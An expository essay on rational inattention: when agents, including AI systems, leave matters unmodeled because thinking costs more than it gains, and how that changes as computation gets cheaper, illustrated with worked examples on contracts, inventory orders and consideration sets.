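# Falling costs of computation and whether rational inattention fades as AI capability grows

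## What does it mean to leave something unmodeled for good reason?

Rational inattention means leaving a question unexamined, or examining it only coarsely, because a better model would take more effort than it is worth. The agent doing this may be a person, a firm or an AI system. Someone who has bought the same brand of salt for twenty years without comparing prices is inattentive in this way, and is probably right to be. The term comes from economics. Stevens (2022) summarizes its premises: information is abundant but hard to gather and absorb, people choose how much of it to acquire, and incentives affect that choice. Researchers in artificial intelligence reached much the same idea by asking when a computer should stop calculating and act.

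According to a well-known argument, capable agents will want accurate beliefs whatever else they want. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation, improve themselves and come to approximate rational economic behavior. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued more generally that agents with very different goals will all value intelligence and many kinds of information, because better reasoning leads to decisions that bring them closer to their goals.

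Bostrom immediately qualified the argument by noting that an agent may prefer less knowledge if knowledge takes time, effort, storage or processing. A clever bookmaker can sell an agent with inconsistent probabilities a set of bets that together are certain to lose. But if the agent never meets such a bookmaker, the inconsistency does it almost no harm and fixing it would be a waste. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

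A capable agent has reason to learn more about almost everything, but it also has reason to leave most things unmodeled, largely because thinking about them takes computation. Computation can get cheaper for an AI system, and if it does, some of the system's ignorance should go away. But some ignorance has nothing to do with the price of computation, and an agent that can think more may also find more to think about.

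### What an hour of thought is worth

Suppose a shop owner can sign a contract that earns $100 if the customer is reliable and loses $100 if not. The owner thinks there is a 60% chance that the customer is reliable. Signing earns 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 dollars on average and refusing earns nothing, so the owner signs. An owner who knew whether the customer was reliable would sign only if they were, and would earn 0.6 × 100 = 60 dollars on average. The $40 difference is the value of perfect information about the customer. More generally, the value of information is how much a decision is expected to improve if you learn something before making it.

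The owner can't buy the truth about a customer, but knows this one's payment history by heart. An hour spent working out what that history implies would give a verdict that is right 80% of the time. An owner who follows the verdict signs with a reliable customer 48% of the time and with an unreliable one 8% of the time, which averages 40 dollars, so the hour is worth 20 dollars. This gain is called a value of computation. It is the same kind of improvement that new information would bring, but it comes from thinking further about what the owner already knows. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) makes the same distinction between external information and internal information that results from thinking.

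Now let each further hour halve the chance of a wrong verdict. The second hour adds 10 dollars, the third 5, the fourth 2.50. How long the owner should study depends on what an hour costs:

| Price of an hour (dollars) | Hours of study | Chance of a wrong verdict | Loss compared with knowing the truth, before study costs (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | no verdict | 40 |
| 15 | 1 | 20% | 20 |
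| 8 | 2 | 10% | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 5% | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.25% | 1.25 |

The stopping rule behind the table is to examine a matter until the next unit of effort costs more than it gains. At 25 dollars the owner never starts. The customer's reliability then stays unmodeled, which means that the owner spends nothing on it and keeps the starting guess of 60%. In symbols, a piece of thinking is worth doing when

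E(value of the best action after thinking) − (value of the best action now) > cost of thinking.

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) states the same condition but defines the value of computation net of its cost, so an agent stops when no computation has a positive value.

Judging a computation only by its immediate benefit can mislead. Suppose one hour of thought gave the owner a verdict that was right just 60% of the time. Even an unfavourable verdict would leave the odds even, so the owner might as well sign anyway, and the hour would be worth nothing. If a second hour raised the accuracy to 80%, the two hours together would be worth 20 dollars. At 8 dollars an hour they would cost only 16, but an owner who judged each hour separately would never start. Hay, Russell and colleagues note in *Selecting Computations* (2012) that the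 one-step rule tends to stop too early for this reason, since changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. The fuller rule, given in *Learning to select computations* (2017), counts everything the agent would gain by continuing in the best way after a computation and subtracts the cost of all that further thinking.

Saving time can also be a good reason to stop a calculation early. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) considers a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program must advise whether to put her on a ventilator. Needless ventilation risks a long hospital stay and pneumonia, while delay risks cardiac arrest if her lungs are failing. The program calculated upper and lower bounds on the probability of respiratory failure, and on a computer of the time the gap between them halved about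 every 36 seconds. In sample runs, the answer could cross the threshold for treatment well before the calculation finished, and further precision then only delayed treatment. The program's network had 37 nodes. A present-day computer can handle a network of that size exactly in a fraction of a second, so there is no longer a reason to stop early in this case. But exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, so in the worst case the work grows explosively with size, and larger networks can bring the problem back.

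### How the idea arose

Economists developed the main ideas early. Herbert Simon replaced the perfectly rational chooser with one who stops at the first option that is good enough, and later pointed out that abundant information makes attention scarce. In 1961, George Stigler described a buyer who keeps shopping around until one more inquiry costs more than it is likely to save. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, supplied the mathematics. In that model, agents' actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of finite capacity, as the engineer Claude Shannon defined the term. The formal model of attention across many matters developed from this work.

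Hay and colleagues recount that James Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed in 1968 that a machine could choose its calculations by their expected effect on its decision. Good was thinking of chess. He also distinguished Type I rationality, which ignores the resources that reasoning uses, from Type II, which takes them into account. Horvitz (2013) argued in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, which dates from 1987, that theories of rationality should account for the resources that inference uses, and that under time pressure a rough approximation can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then formulated the choice of computations as a decision problem and tried this approach on Othello.

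Their calculation is now used in training language models. De Sabbata and colleagues rewarded two small open models from Meta for reasoning that made the correct answer more probable, and penalized them for every token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. Compared with a similar training method without the penalty, the models wrote 23–32% fewer tokens on average with equal or slightly better accuracy, and the difference in length between responses to hard and easy questions widened. But the researchers set the penalty, so a model that skips a line of thought because of it has not itself judged the matter to be worth little.

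Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) argue in *Are More Tokens Rational?* that models economize on computation even without a penalty for using it. They gave DeepSeek and Qwen models puzzles in which two out of as many as sixteen variables determined an outcome. As the number of variables grew, the models shifted from testing pairs one by one towards ruling out impossible pairs. This shift is sensible, but the experiment varied only the difficulty of the puzzles and not the penalty for computation, so the result fits a model that only seeks the right answer about as well as one that weighs effort against gain.

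### When evidence is free

Good proved in 1967 that an agent never lowers the expected value of its decision by making a free observation first. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) sets out the proof and finds versions of the result in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics.

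The proof compares two plans. An agent that acts now must pick one act for every case the observation might have revealed. An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each case. Write f(j, k) for what act j contributes to expected value in case k, weighted by the probability of that case. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

In the contract, signing contributes 40 dollars when the verdict is favourable and −20 when it is unfavourable, while refusing contributes nothing. The left side is 40 + 0 = 40 and the right side is 40 − 20 = 20. The two sides are equal only if the same act is best for every possible observation.

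Good's inequality concerns evidence from outside the agent, and an agent in Savage's theory has already drawn every conclusion from what it knows. The inequality also applies to thinking if we treat the result of a calculation as something the agent hasn't yet observed, as Hay and colleagues do. The agent then needs sensible expectations about its own calculations.

Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that "free" evidence takes no money or time and forgoes no other opportunity. The theorem also requires that looking has no effect on the events that decide whether an act succeeds, and that the agent updates its probabilities by the standard rule and then takes the best act. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, collects cases that break these conditions. Looking up the murderer spoils a crime novel. If a reliable predictor has put less money in the boxes of people who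 peek, it is better not to peek. Ahmed and Salow add the case of a clock face with 60 unmarked positions, which a viewer can read only to within one position. When the hand points at an odd number, two of the three positions the viewer cannot rule out are even, so a glance favours the wrong answer. Someone betting on odd or even therefore does better not to look.

Such exceptions are real but narrow, whereas the requirement about cost fails every day and may keep failing even when computers are very cheap. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. If resources were free, it would count the paperclips and recheck the count endlessly, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. Most agents do have something else to do, so their computation has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of the same machine. *Random Discrete Adjustment*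 (2017) treats the cost of information this way, as the value of a manager's attention on other tasks. A cheaper chip does not lower that cost if the agent has also taken on more work.

### Irrelevant matters and expensive ones

If an unreliable customer earned the owner 10 dollars instead of losing 100, the owner would sign the contract whether or not the customer was reliable. Finding out would then be worth nothing, even though the owner would know no more than before and a good deal of money would still depend on the answer. A matter can thus go unmodeled because it affects no decision, or because it affects one but costs too much to examine. The cost of examining it makes a difference only in the second case.

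Hay and colleagues proved that the expected number of computations an optimal agent performs is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For the original contract, this gives a ceiling of 40/c hours at a price of c dollars an hour, so a thousandfold fall in the price raises the ceiling a thousandfold. The owner in the table stops far below this ceiling. In the altered contract, perfect information is worth nothing, so the ceiling is zero at any positive price.

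Gilbert Harman's principle that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities" is the philosophical form of the first case. Harman used it in 1986 against the view that people ought to believe everything that follows from what they already believe. Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (2022), in *In Defense of Clutter*, discuss Jane Friedman's stricter version, which says that a person should not have beliefs about a subject if having them serves none of that person's interests. They find this too strong. If the question of whether a neighbor will carry an umbrella happens to cross your mind, and the answer follows at once from things you know, they see nothing wrong with believing it. They instead criticize asking pointless questions, because the time and effort go into asking and considering them.

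Their version fits rational inattention better, since an agent saves effort by not opening a question. They also doubt that storage is scarce enough to justify much worry about trivial beliefs. They suggest that the speed and accuracy of thought are a more pressing concern, since a mind full of trivia might think less quickly and accurately. If so, abundant memory alone would not make trivial beliefs harmless.

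Which of the two cases a matter falls under can change. A fact about a hot burner on the stove stops mattering when the stove's owner moves house, and a fact that was trivial can start to matter when an agent takes on new goals. An agent also does not always know which case applies. Finding out takes thought too, and *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* reports that choosing one's computations optimally is intractable, although some thought about where to think is better than none. An agent can therefore have good reason to neglect a matter that would have been worth studying.

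### Price, budget and stakes

A rational agent could ignore less if the price of thinking fell, as in the table, if its time budget grew, or if the stakes rose. Suppose the owner has ten separate contracts like the original and only eight hours. Two contracts go unexamined, and one more hour would be worth 20 dollars, which is the shadow price of the owner's time. With thirty hours, the owner can spend three on every contract, and the shadow price drops to 2.50 dollars. The stakes are how much a wrong decision changes the payoff. If every sum in the original contract were ten times larger, the first hour of study would be worth 200 dollars, and the owner would study for at least three hours at 25 dollars an hour, a price that had previously ruled out any study.

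Whether ignorance has shrunk also depends on what one counts. Suppose the owner faces the ten contracts and a thousand small questions, each of which would also take an hour to study and whose answer would be worth ten cents. At 25 dollars an hour, the owner ignores all 1,010 and loses 500 dollars compared with knowing everything. At 1 dollar an hour, the owner studies the contracts closely but still ignores the small questions. The number of ignored matters has fallen by one percent, and the loss from inaccurate beliefs has fallen from 500 dollars to about 112.

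## Which ignored matters does an agent take up first when thinking gets cheaper?

The contract in the previous section depended on a yes-or-no question. Many decisions depend on a quantity, such as how much of a product to order, and a small error does less harm than a large one. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) describes the standard economic model of attention to such quantities, and *An Attention-Based Theory of Mental Accounting* (Kőszegi and Matějka, 2018) solves it for many quantities at once. In this model, an agent takes up ignored matters in a definite order, starting with those where a wrong guess would do a lot of harm and the agent is unsure of its guess.

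### The cutoff

Suppose the shop owner must decide each week how much to order of five products. Demand for product i follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) around the owner's starting guess. Its variance sᵢ is the average squared distance between demand and the guess. An order that misses demand by e units costs wᵢe² dollars, so the weight wᵢ measures how much accuracy matters. An owner who orders the starting guess loses an average of wᵢsᵢ dollars a week on that product, which is the value at stake.

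Study reduces the variance from sᵢ to some remaining error dᵢ. The model charges for study according to how much uncertainty it removes, which it measures by Shannon's entropy. For a bell curve, getting from sᵢ to dᵢ takes

½ ln(sᵢ/dᵢ) nats.

A nat is about 1.44 bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Cutting an error to a quarter takes one bit, however large the error was at first. If a nat costs λ dollars and the five demands are independent, the owner chooses the remaining errors to minimize

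Σᵢ [wᵢdᵢ + (λ/2) ln(sᵢ/dᵢ)], with dᵢ ≤ sᵢ.

The owner can solve this for each product separately. Removing a little more error from product i saves wᵢ dollars per unit of error and costs λ/(2dᵢ). That cost is lowest at the start, when dᵢ still equals sᵢ, and it rises as the error shrinks. If wᵢ is no more than λ/(2sᵢ), even the first step doesn't pay. Otherwise the owner continues until cost and saving are equal, which happens at dᵢ = λ/(2wᵢ). The solution is therefore

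dᵢ = min(sᵢ, λ/(2wᵢ)).

The owner does not model a product if wᵢsᵢ ≤ λ/2. On every product above that cutoff, the owner still loses λ/2 dollars a week.

Information theorists call this rule reverse water-filling, with λ/2 as the water level. The agent studies a matter only if the value at stake exceeds λ/2, and studies it until the remaining loss falls to λ/2. It ignores all other matters and bears their full loss. When thinking gets cheaper, λ/2 falls, and the agent first takes up the ignored matter with the most value at stake.

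Let the values at stake be 8, 2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0 dollars. The last product has nothing at stake because its supplier takes back unsold stock and refills the shelf on request. At a λ of 16 or more, the owner studies nothing and loses $10.60 a week. At lower prices the results are:

| λ (dollars per nat) | Cutoff (dollars) | Products the owner studies | Remaining loss on each product (dollars) | Total loss (dollars) | Information used (nats) |
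|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 2.6 | 1.39 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.7 | 3.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0 | 0.2 | 5.88 |

The owner ignores the fifth product whenever λ is above zero. At λ = 2, most of the remaining loss comes from the two products the owner does study, because the owner studies them only coarsely.

The order in which an agent takes up ignored matters depends on how much they vary as well as how important they are. A product with a weight of 100 and a variance of 0.001 has 10 cents at stake, so it comes after a product with a weight of 1 and a variance of 0.5, which has 50 cents at stake. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt used this in 2009 to explain why prices respond quickly to some news and slowly to other news. Conditions in a firm's own market vary more than conditions in the economy as a whole, so a firm that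 has to study them separately pays more attention to its own market.

The variance in the formula is the agent's own estimate of its uncertainty, and the agent may be overconfident. Suppose the weight is 8 and the owner thinks the variance for the first product is 0.1 when it is really 1. The owner estimates that ignoring the product loses 80 cents a week, so at λ = 2 the owner ignores it, but the actual loss is 8 dollars a week. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that wrong starting beliefs can do extra harm in this model because they also misdirect attention. A lower λ does help here, because the owner will start to study the product once λ falls below 1.6.

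### Stakes, prices and budgets

Suppose that λ is 2 and every ordering mistake becomes five times as expensive. The owner now minimizes 5Σwᵢdᵢ plus the cost of study. Dividing this expression by five doesn't change the best choice, and it leaves the original weights with an attention cost of λ/5, or 0.4. The owner therefore studies three products, just as in the earlier case where λ was 0.4. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, make the same point about choices between separate options, where multiplying all payoffs by k changes behavior exactly as dividing λ by k would. A bonus paid regardless of what the owner orders would have no effect, because attention depends only on payoff differences relative to the cost of information, as Csaba (2021) notes in *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs*.

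Cheaper thinking and higher stakes affect losses differently. When thinking became five times cheaper, the owner's loss fell from $2.60 to $0.70. When the stakes rise fivefold instead, the same remaining errors cost $3.50, so the owner loses more than the original $2.60 despite ignoring less. As a share of everything at stake, the loss falls from 25% to 7% in both cases.

Some agents, like those in Sims's original model, have a fixed amount of attention and cannot get more. An owner with 1.39 nats a week would divide them just as an owner who pays 2 dollars per nat does, so the shadow price is 2 dollars per nat. If all stakes rise fivefold, the owner with the fixed budget keeps dividing attention as before, unlike the owner who pays, and the shadow price rises to 10 dollars.

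A new matter also affects the two owners differently. Suppose the shop adds a sixth product with 8 dollars at stake. The owner who pays by the nat buys about one more nat and treats the other products as before. The owner with 1.39 nats must take attention from other products. The shadow price doubles to 4 dollars, the cutoff rises to 2, and the owner stops modeling the second product. Maćkowiak and colleagues cite a similar model of financial contagion by Mondria and Quintana-Domeque. Investors with limited attention turn from a healthy market to a distressed one, which links two markets that would be independent if investors could buy attention at a constant price.

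Maćkowiak and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that agents choose how much information to process. They add that fatigue can make each further unit take more effort than the last, which would put a tired person somewhere between the two owners.

### An endless supply of small matters

The five products make a short list, but the list of things an agent could study has no obvious end. Below the questions worth dollars there are questions worth cents, and below those are questions worth fractions of a cent. Suppose the number of matters with more than t dollars at stake is

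N(t) = 100/√t.

One hundred matters then have more than a dollar at stake, a thousand have more than a cent, and ten thousand have more than a hundredth of a cent. At a cutoff of c dollars, the agent studies the N(c) matters above it. It loses c on each of these and the full value at stake on each of the others. The total is

∫₀ᶜ N(t) dt = 200√c.

When the cutoff falls from one dollar to one cent, the agent studies 1,000 matters instead of 100, and its loss falls from 200 dollars to 20. Infinitely many matters remain unmodeled, and unmodeled matters account for half of the loss at either cutoff. An agent with a fixed budget could get the same improvement only by processing ten times as much information.

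Here, the loss from ignoring matters falls to zero as the price of computation does, even though the agent still ignores infinitely many of them at every price. The loss and the number of ignored matters also moved differently in the owner's thousand small questions, but less sharply.

How fast the loss falls depends on how common small matters are. If another power replaces the square root, so that N(t) = 100/tᵇ, then b must be between 0 and 1, because at 1 or above the total stakes of the small matters would be infinite. Lowering the cutoff a hundredfold then multiplies the number of matters under study by 100ᵇ and divides the loss by 100¹⁻ᵇ. If b is 0.1, small matters are relatively scarce, so the agent takes up only 1.6 times as many matters and its loss falls by 98%. If b is 0.9, it takes up 63 times as many and its loss falls by just 37%. An agent with very many tiny concerns will therefore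 gain much less from a fall in the cost of computation than an agent with a few large ones.

### Matters that are connected

The owner could solve for each product separately because the demands were independent. Suppose instead that the shop sells umbrellas and raincoats, each with a weight of 1 and a variance of 0.6. At λ = 2 the cutoff is 1 dollar, so neither product is worth studying on its own. But if their demands have a correlation of 0.8, mostly because both depend on the weather, the owner can split them into a common movement, with 1.08 dollars at stake, and a difference, with 0.12. Only the common movement exceeds the cutoff, so the owner studies the weather and ignores whether customers currently prefer umbrellas to raincoats.

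The same approach works generally, even when matters are correlated. *Rational Inattention Lecture 2* (Dean, 2022) describes a solution by Chad Fulton in which the agent recombines correlated matters into independent ones and applies water-filling to those. Dividing up the world differently therefore changes the number of ignored matters but not the loss.

Even independent matters become connected if the decisions about them interact. Kőszegi and Matějka consider a consumer who is unsure how much they would enjoy each of several goods. Suppose the goods are two kinds of dinner and two kinds of show, where the dinners are close substitutes for each other, as are the shows, but a dinner is a weaker substitute for a show. In one of Kőszegi and Matějka's numerical examples, the consumer thinks about none of this when λ is 1 or more. Once λ falls below 1, they compare the two dinners and compare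 the two shows, but keep the total for each pair fixed. They weigh dinners against shows only when λ is below 0.5, and reconsider how much to consume altogether only when it is below 0.25. They compare close substitutes first because choosing the wrong one of two similar goods would hurt them most. At intermediate values of λ, this consumer looks like someone with a fixed entertainment budget.

Kőszegi and Matějka also prove that the agent never needs more independent pieces of information than it has decisions to make. A manager who sets one price based on a thousand costs needs to learn only one number, the weighted sum of costs that determines the best price. The other 999 independent combinations of those costs don't affect the best price, so the manager ignores them as long as learning about them takes any effort. This assumes that the manager can learn about the sum directly. If the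 manager can only look up costs one at a time, each cost has to meet the cutoff by itself.

### Options that nobody considers

When an agent chooses between separate options, rational inattention can make it disregard some of them completely. Matějka and McKay show that an agent who pays for information by the nat picks option i with probability

Pᵢ e^(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ Pⱼ e^(vⱼ/λ),

where vᵢ is the option's true payoff and Pᵢ is how often the agent picks it on average across all the circumstances it thinks possible. The agent's best plan determines the Pᵢ, and for some options the best value is zero. The agent then never picks such an option, no matter how good it turns out to be. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, give exact conditions for which options remain. These form the consideration set, which marketing researchers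 had long used to describe shoppers who compare only a few brands. *discrete choice in marketing through the lens of rational inattention* (2023) derives from the same theory why shoppers also disregard some features of the products they do compare.

In one of Dean's examples, an agent looks for the single good option among several. Suppose a buyer gains one dollar from picking the one good brand out of five and nothing from any other. The buyer's starting probabilities μ₁ to μ₅ are 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. Write δ = e^(1/λ) − 1. The buyer considers the K most promising brands, where K satisfies

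μ_K > (μ₁ + … + μ_K)/(K + δ) ≥ μ_(K+1).

At λ = 4 the buyer takes the first brand without looking. The second enters the consideration set when λ falls below 3.48, the third below 0.77, the fourth below 0.53 and the fifth below 0.36. As with the five products, the buyer always adds the most promising of the neglected brands next.

However, agents start considering unlikely options surprisingly early. If the fifth brand had only a one-in-a-million chance of being the good one, the buyer would start to consider it when λ fell below 0.072. Making the chance 50,000 times smaller lowers this threshold only fivefold. The threshold falls so little because a question about a very unlikely event almost always gets the expected answer, so on average it removes little uncertainty and takes almost no attention.

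In real searches, looking in an unlikely place often takes as much effort as looking in a likely one. Maćkowiak and colleagues mention a 1977 experiment by Shaw and Shaw in which people made larger errors when a signal appeared in an unusual location. If entropy had determined the effort of looking, the errors would not have depended on how likely the location was. Rare possibilities may therefore stay out of consideration for longer than the entropy formula implies.

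The buyer could rank the brands one by one, but Caplin and colleagues show that in more complex problems an option's rank depends on all the others. Matějka and McKay give the example of a traveler choosing between a red bus, a blue bus and a train. The train is worth 0.5 for certain, and each bus is equally likely to be fast, and worth 1, or slow, and worth 0, so all three are worth the same on average. Suppose the correlation between the two buses' speeds is −0.6, so that usually just one of them is fast. The train is the best choice only when both buses are slow, which happens one time in ten. The traveler doesn't consider the train until λ falls below 0.24, because it is better to use attention to find out which bus is fast. If the correlation were −1, one bus would always be fast and the train would never be worth considering, even if information were free.

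An agent can also take up a neglected option when thinking has become no easier. Suppose an agent can take a safe payoff of 0.5 or a gamble that pays 1 in unusual circumstances and 0 in normal ones. At λ = 0.5, an agent who is 80% sure that circumstances are normal takes the safe payoff without checking. Now suppose the agent is also offered an option that pays 5 in normal circumstances and loses 5 in unusual ones. The agent now has good reason to find out which circumstances hold. If they are unusual, it will usually take the gamble it used to ignore. Matějka and McKay prove that adding an option can have this effect.

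An agent can also stop paying attention to something because one of its options improves. Csaba (2019) explains in *Attentional Complements* that improving the worse of two options can make the information that used to separate them useless, and the agent may then turn its attention elsewhere. The altered contract in the previous section is an example. Changes in an agent's opportunities can lead it to drop matters as well as take up new ones, even if thinking keeps getting cheaper.

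### Other ways of charging for thought

All these results assume that uncertainty costs the same to remove whatever it is about. Kőszegi and Matějka assumed this to isolate the effect of stakes, and wrote that they knew of no evidence on the precise form of attention costs. If a nat of information about product i instead costs λᵢ, the owner ranks products by wᵢsᵢ/λᵢ and may take up a trivial, easy matter before an important, difficult one. The order then stays the same if all the costs fall by the same proportion, but if only one kind of thinking gets cheaper, matters of that kind move up. Laboratory tests by Dean and Nathaniel Neligh favored a version of the model in which some circumstances are harder to tell apart than others.

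The order can also change if the agent pays for each observation rather than each nat of information. Suppose the owner learns about demand only by collecting sales records, which are all equally noisy and cost the same. The first record is then worth about wᵢsᵢ², so its value rises with the square of the variance. If one product has a weight of 8 and a variance of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.5 and a variance of 1, an owner who pays by the nat takes up the first product earlier, because it has 80 cents at stake and the other has 50. An owner who pays by the record starts with the second, because they already know demand for the first fairly well and would learn little from one more noisy record.

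Under the entropy cost, an agent never becomes certain of anything that affects its payoff as long as thinking has a positive cost. Csaba studied a wider family of cost functions under which an agent may learn some events for certain, and the conditions for considering an option also change. Maćkowiak and colleagues still expect agents to generally pay more attention to more important matters under most reasonable changes to the cost function.

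A fixed fee for taking up a matter makes a larger difference. In Sims's example, a prospector can find out whether there is oil underground only by drilling a test well, and most of the cost is the drilling. Suppose each product the owner studies requires a market report that costs 50 cents a week. At λ = 2, studying the second product would reduce the loss by one dollar and take 69 cents' worth of thought. The gain of 31 cents is less than the fee, so the owner drops the product. The owner would study it again if thinking became cheap enough, but would never study a product with less than 50 cents at stake, even if thinking were free.

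## How much more does an agent learn when the price of learning falls?

A fixed fee is one reason an agent may still ignore a matter when thinking gets cheaper. Another is that a little thinking often changes no decision. In the shop owner's original contract, for example, a verdict that was right 60% of the time was worth nothing. A verdict on that contract that is right with probability a is worth 100a − 60 dollars, or nothing if a is below 0.6.

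Suppose the verdict is 50% accurate without study, and each hour of study adds ten percentage points. The first hour is worth nothing and each of the next four is worth 10 dollars, so all five are worth 40 dollars, an average of 8 dollars an hour. The owner studies for five hours and learns the truth if an hour costs less than 8 dollars, and doesn't study at all if it costs more. A fall in the price from 25 dollars to 9 therefore has no effect on how long the owner studies, but a further fall to 7 raises it from zero to five hours.

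### When the first scrap of information is worthless

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, under seemingly mild conditions, the marginal value of information is zero when an agent has none. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, generalized the theorem and showed that it requires the agent's best choice to change only slightly when its beliefs change slightly. It also requires a small amount of information to move those beliefs only slightly, whatever the information turns out to be.

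The owner's weekly stock order shows why a very small amount of information is worth almost nothing. If a hint moves the owner's estimate of demand by e units, the best order also moves by e units. The loss from a wrong order is proportional to the square of the error, so the hint saves an amount proportional to e². If a tenth of the effort moves the estimate a tenth as far, it brings only a hundredth of the gain, so when each unit of effort costs the same, the owner will not buy just a little information. Chade and Schlee prove that measuring information in different units doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how the gain compares with the cost.

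Their examples also show how the theorem can fail. An agent who is indifferent between two actions benefits from even a slight hint, because it breaks the tie. A little information also has value if it brings a small chance of settling the question completely, as when an investigator might find a signed confession. Chade and Schlee consider their conditions strong, but they doubt that any general model can rule out a range in which returns increase.

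De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, sort agents into three types and illustrate them with a customer deciding whether to insure a valuable object. In their numerical example, the customer buys insurance only if the chance of a loss is above about 33%. Suppose the customer learns that the chance is higher or lower than they thought by a small amount ε. A customer whose initial estimate was well below the threshold stays uninsured either way and gains nothing from the information. A customer whose estimate was exactly at the threshold gains an amount proportional to ε. A customer whose estimate was above it adjusts the level of cover and gains an amount proportional to ε².

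The value of a little effort also depends on how quickly ε grows with effort. If the customer watches a steady stream of noisy data, beliefs move in proportion to the square root of the time spent. The first moment of watching is still worth nothing to the customer who is well below the threshold, but it has positive value for the one who is adjusting their cover, because that value is proportional to ε², which now grows in proportion to time. An agent who learns about a quantity from independent observations is in the second customer's position, so the Radner–Stiglitz problem mostly affects choices between a few distinct actions when the agent already leans clearly towards one of them.

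Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, proves that the problem disappears if the agent can choose the most useful information of any given amount. With a tenth of the budget for a full study, such an agent can take a one-in-ten chance of carrying out the full study, which brings a tenth of the gain on average. Returns therefore never increase, and the first unit of information has positive value. If the agent instead gets information in its least useful form, the first unit is almost always worthless.

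But even an agent who can choose freely may not respond to a price cut. If the owner let chance decide whether to study the contract for five hours, each expected hour would be worth 8 dollars, so the owner still wouldn't start at a price of 9 dollars an hour. As in the model with many matters, the price has to fall below a cutoff before the owner starts learning.

### Demand jumps and then levels off

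*The Demand for Information* (Keppo, Moscarini and Smith, 2005) studies an agent who faces two possible states of the world and can buy many weak, equally noisy observations. At high prices the agent buys none. Once the price falls far enough, demand jumps to a sizeable amount and at first responds strongly to further cuts. It then responds less and less, and its elasticity (the percentage change in demand for each percentage change in price) approaches zero as the price does.

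In the contract example, suppose the owner can buy records of the customer's past dealings, each with a score. The scores of reliable and unreliable customers follow bell curves whose averages differ by only a tenth of their standard deviation, so a single record barely helps the owner tell which kind of customer this is. The owner decides in advance how many records to buy.

| Price of a record (cents) | Records bought | Spending (dollars) | Remaining loss (dollars) |
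|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 | 63 | 6.30 | 32.70 |
| 5 | 209 | 10.50 | 22.60 |
| 1 | 926 | 9.30 | 6.20 |
| 0.1 | 2,393 | 2.40 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 4,028 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

The owner buys no records until the price falls to about 11.9 cents, and then buys 41. Halving the price from 10 cents to 5 more than triples purchases, but cutting it tenfold from 0.1 cents to 0.01 raises them by only 68%. The owner spends the most at prices in the middle of the range. Keppo and colleagues calculate that the smallest worthwhile purchase costs on average more than 2.5% of the payoff at stake, so an agent who starts learning about a matter should buy more than a token amount of information.

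Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, worked out the lower end of this demand curve, and their result covers any finite number of states and actions. They assign each kind of signal a number ρ between 0 and 1 that measures how weak it is. A signal with a ρ of 1 would be useless, and one with a ρ near 0 would almost settle the question. For a yes-or-no hint that is right with probability a, ρ is 2√(a(1 − a)), so a hint that is right 72% of the time has a ρ of 0.9. After n independent signals, the remaining loss is about

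kρⁿ/√n,

where k depends on the agent's beliefs and payoffs. At a low price p, the agent buys about

log p / log ρ

signals. With a ρ of 0.9, that is about 66 signals at a price of 0.001 dollars and 131 at a price of 0.000001. A thousandfold price cut only doubles purchases, and total spending collapses from 6.6 cents to about a hundredth of a cent.

The remaining loss nevertheless falls about a thousandfold. Each further signal removes roughly a tenth of the remaining loss, and the agent stops when that reduction is worth no more than the signal's price. The final loss is therefore about ten times the price, or one cent at the higher price and a thousandth of a cent at the lower one. The result was similar for the owner's five products, with a loss of λ/2 on each product under study. When signals like these are available, learning modestly more can remove nearly all the harm from inaccurate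 beliefs.

If there are more than two possible states, the errors an agent still makes when the price of learning is low mostly come from confusing the two states that are hardest to tell apart. Moscarini and Smith show that this holds whatever the agent's beliefs and payoffs, because the agent needs fewer signals to distinguish any other pair.

### Slower returns

The loss falls this quickly because every signal is independent of the others and as informative as the first. Thinking often doesn't work this way, because an agent usually has its best ideas early and its later thoughts partly repeat them.

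Suppose the value of a decision grows with the logarithm of the computation behind it, so that each tenfold increase in computation adds 10 dollars. After C units, the next unit of computation is worth 10/(C ln 10) dollars. The agent buys computation until this value equals the price, so it spends 10/ln 10, or about 4.34 dollars, at every price. If the price falls tenfold, the agent buys ten times as much computation and gains another 10 dollars. But a decision with 40 dollars at stake can gain this way only four times, so its value must eventually grow more slowly than the logarithm.

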